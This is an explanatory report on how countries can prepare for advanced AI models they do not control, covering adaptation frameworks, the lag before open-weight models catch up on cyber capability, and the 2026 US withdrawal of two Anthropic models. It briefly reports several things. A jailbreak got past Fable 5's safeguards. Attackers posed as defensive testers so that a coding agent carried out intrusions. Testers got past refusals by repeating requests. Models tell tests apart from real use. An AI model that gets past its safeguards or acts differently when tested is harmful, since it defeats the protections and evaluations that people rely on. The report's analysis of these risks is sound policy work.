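# Societal resilience and preparedness for advanced AI, including models a region does not control

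## What does resilience to advanced AI mean?

Societal resilience to advanced AI is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms from AI systems. Researchers and governments study it alongside the better-known effort to make AI systems themselves safe, and draw much of their thinking from disaster planning, public health and climate policy. The subject is most pressing for countries that do not build the most capable models, which is nearly all of them. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Computing power was even more concentrated, with the United States holding three quarters of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters that year and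 China 15 per cent.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running it to compute an output from an input is called inference.

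Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but running one requires only enough suitable computers to serve its users. A country that cannot train a frontier model may therefore still be able to run one if it can get the weights.

A region often cannot control the AI models its people use. Under hosted access, the provider keeps a model's weights on machines it controls, and users send requests over a network, either through an application such as a chatbot or through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The provider can monitor how people use the model, fix a flaw for every user at once, and stop serving a customer or a country.

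An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and the developer cannot take the model back. But a malicious user can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer will not see this happen. Sites that distribute models can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined user will have saved the file or will find it elsewhere. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. Their developers usually withhold the training data and training code, so users can run and alter the model but not reproduce it.

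The line between the two kinds of access is not entirely firm, because closed weights can leak. Meta once offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week the weights were on the open internet.

Either kind of model may be foreign-built, meaning its developer works outside the jurisdiction of the people who use it or are affected by it.

### Three different aims

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish three aims. One is to make the model safe, such as by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Another is to control who gets it, by releasing it in stages or keeping it behind an API. The third is resilience, which means taking the model and its spread as given and making society able to live with them.

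*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups the first two aims together as "capability-modifying" interventions, because both change which capabilities exist or who can access them. It calls the third adaptation, defined as a reduction in the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". This definition holds the capability and its diffusion fixed. If the same model is equally easy to obtain in two countries, the one that suffers less harm from it is better adapted.

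Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions, which tackles the problem at its source, and adaptation, such as flood defences and new crops, which reduces the damage from whatever warming still occurs. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. A companion essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, uses the example of cars, where road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because speed limits and drink-driving laws are adaptation in the sense above, whereas a crumple zone changes the car itself and so counts as making the product safe.

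Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on safe models and restricted access. First, although the best models are growing more expensive to train, the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance is falling. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing; two years later the firm Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. Restricting a given level of capability therefore means policing a growing number of increasingly small developers. Second, safeguards are weak, because some developers leave them out and some users remove them. Third, restrictions limit beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

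Bernardi and colleagues present these as arguments for adding adaptation to the other two aims. They do not show that adaptation could replace safeguards, and some critics fear that talk of resilience will excuse reckless release. But a country without frontier developers has a simpler reason to adapt. Decisions about training and release happen abroad, under foreign law, so what the country can control is mostly its own adaptation.

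### From a capability to its consequences

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five stages to find out where a society can act. First, someone develops a capability. It then spreads to users, a stage they call diffusion. Next, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. That use leads to an initial harm, which in a case of misuse is the first success of the wrongdoer's plan. The initial harm then leads to a wider impact, such as deaths, economic loss or damage to national security.

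The running example is spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker tailors a deceptive message to one victim. The use occurs when a criminal has a new general-purpose model write such messages in bulk, aimed at the employees of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into the company's files. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which either copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

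The model's developer can intervene at the start of this chain by training the model to refuse or by cutting off customers who break the rules. If this fails, or if the criminal has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, there are still three chances to intervene, one before each of the later stages.

Avoidance makes the harmful use itself harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make the names and contact details of its staff harder to find. The state can threaten punishment, which counts as avoidance because the threat deters people before they commit the crime, even though a prison sentence comes afterward.

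Defence means trying to keep the messages from succeeding once they arrive. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious mail, and restrict the most sensitive files to a handful of people who need a colleague's approval to open them. With that approval rule, an attacker can't reach those files by fooling just one employee.

Remedy means limiting the harm once the thief has the files. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones. The government could make it less tempting for engineers to work for the foreign buyer, since building a weapon from stolen plans often takes know-how that the plans do not contain.

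The companion essay considers the same capability used for financial scams, which call for different measures. Spam filters provide the defence, and insurance or a compensation scheme provides the remedy. Neither compensation for a stolen weapon design nor decoy documents for a defrauded pensioner would help. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise choosing one specific use, harm or impact before looking for measures, since a category like "AI-enabled phishing" is too broad to prepare for.

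For an attack on critical infrastructure, the scheme yields sensible and rather familiar remedies, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. The scheme is harder to apply when nobody intends harm. In the paper's scenario of gradual loss of control, institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient, until important decisions are made on a large scale without effective human oversight. No single event marks the initial harm, and the proposed remedy, removing harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, assumes that someone still has the power to remove them.

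The framework is a way of finding options. It does not rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any particular measure works.

### The cycle of adaptation

A list of measures goes out of date as capabilities change, so adaptation has to be a continuing process. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
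2. Identify possible responses and assess them, including their cost and their effect on beneficial uses.
3. Put the chosen responses into practice and measure whether they work, which leads back to the first step.

Each step can fail for its own reasons. The second may require a new invention, as protecting people in car crashes once required the airbag. The third may stall even when everyone who needs to act knows the facts, as when societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Societies have less time to respond to AI than they had with tobacco, and AI's harms are usually harder to trace to their causes.

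Dependence on foreign developers starts to matter at the first step. Useful warning can come from plans for large training runs, tests before release, data on who is using the model and for what, and incident reports. The developer holds the earliest of this information. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all. A country in that position tends to enter the cycle late, when the model is already in use and the first incidents are being reported. It has less time to prepare than the developer's home country, and worse information to work with.

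### Returning to the old state or moving to a new one

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues use the wider definition that opened this section, in which adapting is one of four functions. Cyberattacks on a hospital illustrate all four. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps the hospital resist an attack. Dividing its network into sealed segments lets it absorb one, because the wards keep working while technicians isolate the infected part. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. Reporting the incident to a body that learns from many such reports helps the whole sector adapt.

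The wider definition better suits countries that depend on AI models they don't control, because some of the shocks they face involve no attacker or misuse. In those cases, the priority is to keep essential services running during the disruption.

A focus on societal resilience also draws attention to the links between services, which a plan for one institution can easily miss. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching work.

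Little is known about how well resilience measures work against AI-related harm. Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence on how effective these measures are, and they draw their examples from precedents that did not involve AI. Offline backups have a long record against ordinary ransomware, but media literacy campaigns have no comparable record against synthetic video.

Resilience includes both coping with shocks and adapting to risks, and the two can conflict. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes indicators of how prepared a country is, separates coping capacity from adaptive capacity. Coping means responding to a shock and recovering in its immediate aftermath, which keeps the existing system intact. Adapting means planning for and adjusting to risks over years, and can extend to transformation, the replacement of old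 institutions or structures with different ones. For example, a bank that identifies customers by voice over the telephone might suffer a wave of fraud with cloned voices. It could cope by refunding the victims and restoring the service as it was, but it would then be spending money on a procedure that the next wave will defeat. Adapting would mean giving up voice identification, which costs money and annoys customers who liked it.

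The right course depends on whether the shock is likely to return. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so the value of AI to a country depends on the benefits that remain after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If he is right, countries will often be unable to return to their previous state. Coping still matters, since a hospital has to get through an incident before it can redesign anything, but a country that only copes will have to do so repeatedly.

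### Three ways a foreign-built model can do harm

A region can suffer from a foreign-built model in three ways: it can lose access to a model it uses, it can use a model that has faults, or people can use a model it never adopted to harm it.

The risk of losing access to a foreign model became concrete in June 2026, when the US government directed the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The government later lifted the restriction. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (Roy Ka-Wei Lee, The Straits Times, 2026) describes how such a cutoff could affect an ordinary person. A traveller abroad is checking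 a suspicious transaction with a bank's AI assistant, and the assistant stops halfway through the identity check because the model behind it is no longer available.

Loss of access fits awkwardly into the five-stage chain, because the harm comes from a capability being out of reach rather than from its spread. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, restricting access is an intervention on diffusion, one of the tools for making AI less dangerous, but for the people who lose access, the restriction is itself the shock.

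A model's faults are a danger even to users in its home country. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard its use. Foreign users have the same problem, but they know less about the model and have less influence over its maker. Some faults also affect them more. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money platforms in local languages. A developer in California who tests mainly in English could easily overlook it. In a United Nations (2026) statement on the panel's findings, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill spoke of communities "dependent on systems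 built without them in mind".

No purchasing decision can remove a country's exposure to other people's use of AI. A criminal needs only a model and a network connection to send phishing messages to a country whose ministries have banned AI. The panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has little local capacity to limit the damage. Winter-Levy describes governments as afraid of missing the benefits of advanced AI while still bearing the brunt of its harms, and that outcome is likely for a country with few users and weak defences.

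How a region obtains its models changes the first two exposures and leaves the third alone.

| How the region uses foreign-built models | Loss of the model | Faults in the model | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider or its government can end the service | The provider can repair the model for everyone; users cannot inspect it | Remains |
| Open weights on local machines | Nobody can recall copies already on those machines | Users inherit the flaws and must install any repair themselves | Remains |
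| No use | None, unless suppliers depend on a model | None, unless suppliers depend on a model | Remains |

Avoiding AI altogether weakens a country on one of the three counts, though it looks safest on the other two. The models that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders find and fix them, so a country that abstains will face AI-assisted attackers without that help.

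## How soon does a new AI capability reach everyone?

A dangerous new capability usually appears first in a closed model, under its developer's control. Some months later, an open-weight model offers similar abilities to anyone. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes it as a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

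Toner was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but argues that these controls would have to become more intrusive every year and would still fail because of how the costs of AI change over time.

### Rising and falling costs

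*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of building the world's best model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. But matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper, as happened with GPT-3, because chips improve and researchers find training methods that need less computation.

A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but it gets harder each year to stop anyone from getting AI help to engineer smallpox in a garage. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with the enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

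A given capability also gets cheaper to use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro performed about as well overall as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier, in November 2025. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

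Even a widely available model is easier for some people to use than others. The largest open-weight models need racks of specialised chips, which a criminal group can rent but few individuals own. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI (see *Open-weight models*) reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A capability may therefore reach organised groups within months and hobbyists somewhat later.

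### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually estimate how long a new capability takes to reach everyone by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This is a sensible measure because developers can't control a capability once the weights are open. V4-Pro only occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. He compared publicly available models on an index that combines many tests, and found the first day a closed model had scored as high as the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored as high 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model,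 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has since grown to 93 because nobody has published a better open model. The 64-day figure is more relevant for planning defences, since that is how long this level of ability took to spread.

In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI says the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working method of attack on a software flaw. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The top open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released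 in April). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

AISI ran its own tests and compared the release dates of models that performed similarly. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

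AISI's December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has broadly held since July. The models that anyone can download have become more capable over that time.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about which end date to use when measuring the lag. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months covers the period from the spring to mid-October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. If the lag is measured to August, the same scores put it at about four to five months, which is close to AISI's result.

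The lag also depends on which capability is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but in AISI's simulated attacks it performed like a closed model from June, about five months older. Attacking a network requires a model to keep to a plan over many steps, and open-weight models may be weaker at that than at answering questions. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

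The choice of tests can also make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. This is probably because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If so, the buffer before open models catch up is longer than the headline figures suggest.

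Other errors have the opposite effect. Developers keep capable models private before release, so a capability may already be months old when counting starts at its public release. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not make the special effort that a determined attacker would make to get the best out of them.

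No benchmark measures damage. AISI's simulated networks contain no defenders who respond to an intrusion, and a real attack needs more than a working exploit. The weeks after GLM-5.3's release are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a buffer runs out. Early in the autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed, and that even an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. A wave of critical software flaws then emerged in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

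### From lag to exposure

The length of the buffer matters only in relation to the time defenders need. Suppose a closed model can exploit a weakness in hospital equipment, and open-weight models gain the same ability six to seven months later. If hospitals need nine months to fix the weakness, they are exposed for two to three months. If they need five, they finish with one to two months to spare.

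Defenders are exposed for the delay before they start, plus the time they need to make the repair, minus the buffer. If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. A month of delay therefore matters as much as an extra month of repair work. Hospitals that could finish in five months but spend three months deciding what to do are exposed for one to two months.

The next table assumes an immediate start and adds a buffer of four months, the short end of AISI's range.

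| Time needed for the repair | Buffer of 4 months | Buffer of 6 months | Buffer of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1 month exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| 9 months | 5 months exposed | 3 months exposed | 2 months exposed |

A plan that works under one reasonable estimate can therefore fail under another. It makes sense to plan for the short end of the range, because it is better to finish preparing early than late.

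The calculation is based on a single repair with a known end, but repair times vary widely. A web browser can update itself within days, while a hospital scanner may have to wait for its manufacturer to approve new software. The average repair time is a poor measure of the danger, since an attacker can target the slowest organisation.

Publishing the code for a security fix before users receive the update can also reveal the flaw to a skilled reader. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in Firefox. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. Once a capability like this has spread, software makers have much less time to get each fix to users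 before attackers can exploit the flaw.

### What lengthens or shortens the buffer

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. In her view, the useful time to prepare begins with a clear forecast, which may come before any model has the full capability.

Staged release gives trusted users access first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, and the selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 was openly available, and Fasano and colleagues judge it similarly strong at building complete attacks.

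Holding back the model may not have made the buffer any longer. Competitors can still build similar models, though the restriction may slow those who learn from the model's outputs. The clearer benefit is that defenders had the best tools during the buffer and most attackers did not. That helps the organisations on the list and anyone who uses the software they repair. A hospital that runs locally written software gains much less.

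Chinese developers also stage releases, but the stages can be very short. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro over its own network on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Twelve days is enough to test a model and issue a warning, but few organisations could replace a vulnerable system in that time.

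Theft of a model's weights can immediately end the delay before others gain its capabilities. A thief who publishes the weights makes those capabilities available to everyone, as happened when Meta's Llama leaked. A state that secretly steals the weights gains the capabilities alone, and comparisons of published models will not reveal this. Defenders could then believe they have months left to prepare when their most capable adversary already has the capabilities.

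Some attackers can misuse an ordinary account, so they need neither open weights nor a stolen model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators presented the task to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive security testing, and the agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. There was effectively no buffer for this group because it used a commercial model that was still closed, although hosted access did allow Anthropic to notice the campaign.

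The buffer can also shrink after models are released. Toner points out that someone may discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That capability would then be available everywhere without frontier models having shown it first. She expects societies to struggle to adapt if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, and she does not present adaptation as a solution to the danger of people losing control of AI.

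### What a region can do with the time

Most countries control neither the start nor the end of the buffer. American companies largely decide when a capability first appears, and Chinese companies now largely decide when it becomes free to download. By Raschka's figures, the general lag would roughly double, from about three months to about six, if those Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and nothing else changed.

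A region can use the main results that AISI publishes as a warning. A ministry in Nairobi or Lisbon can learn from them what closed models do today and expect open-weight models to do the same within about four to seven months. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave a more direct warning in June 2026, when they called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer reserve such capabilities for benign users.

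Repair time is the part of the calculation that a region can influence most, and much of the work to shorten it does not require a frontier model. Toner suggests, among other measures, teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and planning how the economy would recover from a major one. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries without access to the best models fall behind both attackers and better-equipped defenders. Those countries have even more reason to start the slow work early, such as listing old equipment, finding out who can repair it and deciding who will pay.

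Some repairs will take longer than any plausible buffer. For example, a health ministry might know that its hospitals need nine months to replace a vulnerable system. On the day a closed model first breaks such a system, the ministry can work out that the hospitals may be exposed for up to five months. It then has about four months to arrange a stopgap, such as taking the equipment off the network or having staff do the work by hand.

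## Can a foreign government switch off access to a model?

A government can cut off foreign users of a hosted model by giving an order to the company that runs it. The United States did this in June 2026, and within hours two of Anthropic's models were unavailable to all customers worldwide, including Americans. The Commerce Department's controls on them lasted 18 days. Since then, the US government has kept some influence over who gets new American models and when, mostly through requests to companies and an unpublished framework.

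### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

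On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called officials about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who later called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

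Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests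 in its own defence. But according to New York Times reporting cited by Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading for much the same reason.

Commerce relaxed the controls in stages, and American organisations came first.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | A small group of trusted partners |
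| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | Anyone using Anthropic's own products; cloud platforms to follow | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners at home and abroad |

Before the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

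### Why the order was new

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The June letter applied to every foreign national. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but usually about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

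The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for the licence requirement. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had never used these grounds to require a licence for foreigners everywhere, whatever their country or purpose.

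American export law already treated the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Applying this rule to a model's weights would have been fairly straightforward. But as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers. To reach the customers, the Commerce Department had to treat access to the running model as a release of technology.

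That went against the department's own guidance. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked the power to do so itself.

Commerce's side has two main arguments. The first is that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak because the same rules exempt a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

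The other argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein considers this at least plausible. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In the meantime, a good legal argument was of little use to users abroad, because Anthropic had complied with the order the same evening, despite objecting to it.

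### What users lost

Many customers reach Anthropic's models through another company's cloud platform. On 9 June AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had advertised Fable 5 with "regional data residency", which lets customers keep their data in a chosen part of the world. Four hours after Anthropic received the letter, Amazon posted a notice that it was revoking both models "for all users in all regions" (preserved on Pingoru's outage-tracking page *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). Storing data in Europe or Asia did not preserve access to the model there.

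Microsoft's cloud platform and the programming tool GitHub Copilot also lost access to Fable 5. Running sessions failed and new requests quietly fell back to other models, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). A fallback like this keeps a service running, but users may not realise they are using a different model.

The damage was limited in some ways. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much harm it would do to cut off a model that a hospital or a tax office has relied on for a year. But customers had few protections. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without any contractual remedy.

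Security teams had the most to lose because the underlying model, both sides agreed, was unusually good at finding software flaws. Christakis observes that the order kept the models from a French or British specialist protecting critical infrastructure but did not apply to an American criminal. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the controls. Rozenshtein points out that the foreign-national rule also risked barring some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak.

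### Requests and unpublished rules

The administration had already set out a milder policy in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to new frontier models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed up to ninety days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an essay on the website LessWrong. The order also set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to share information about software vulnerabilities, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of models.

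Events soon gave reason to doubt the word "voluntary". On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to do so and knew who the partners were. OpenAI launched the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in early July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that the treatment of Anthropic is now an implicit threat to every other developer.

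Later in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice through their own security programmes. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to a reprint of the CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

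Outsiders can't easily answer the question, because the Trump administration has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. It finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director has also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

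The trusted partner programme is similarly obscure. Members get access to the most advanced models before public release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies that want to join and cannot find out how it works. A bank in Toronto or Mumbai has no published rule it can use to check whether it could qualify.

### The dispute over British testing

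Britain's experience is a useful guide to what other countries can expect, because it is an especially close ally of the United States and has an unusually capable testing body, AISI. AISI has examined leading American models before release since its creation in 2023, but it has no legal power to demand access to them and depends on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

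In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, explaining, "Because they're American companies". These details come from Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

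Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and limited it to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch as recently as that June.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had since changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

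The reversal left Britain with the same access as before, which either a developer or the US government can end. If AISI has to wait for the models, other countries that use its published results as an early warning will get that warning later.

### An improvised response or a lasting power?

Christakis makes a good case that the June order was improvised. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners. When that failed, officials wanted a power they could use immediately, but no American law provides for recalling an AI model. To use emergency economic powers, the president would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat originating largely abroad. Export controls were available at once, but they apply to foreigners, so the order did too. On this view, the order treated foreigners differently because of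 the legal tool officials chose, and they did not set out to deprive Europe of the models.

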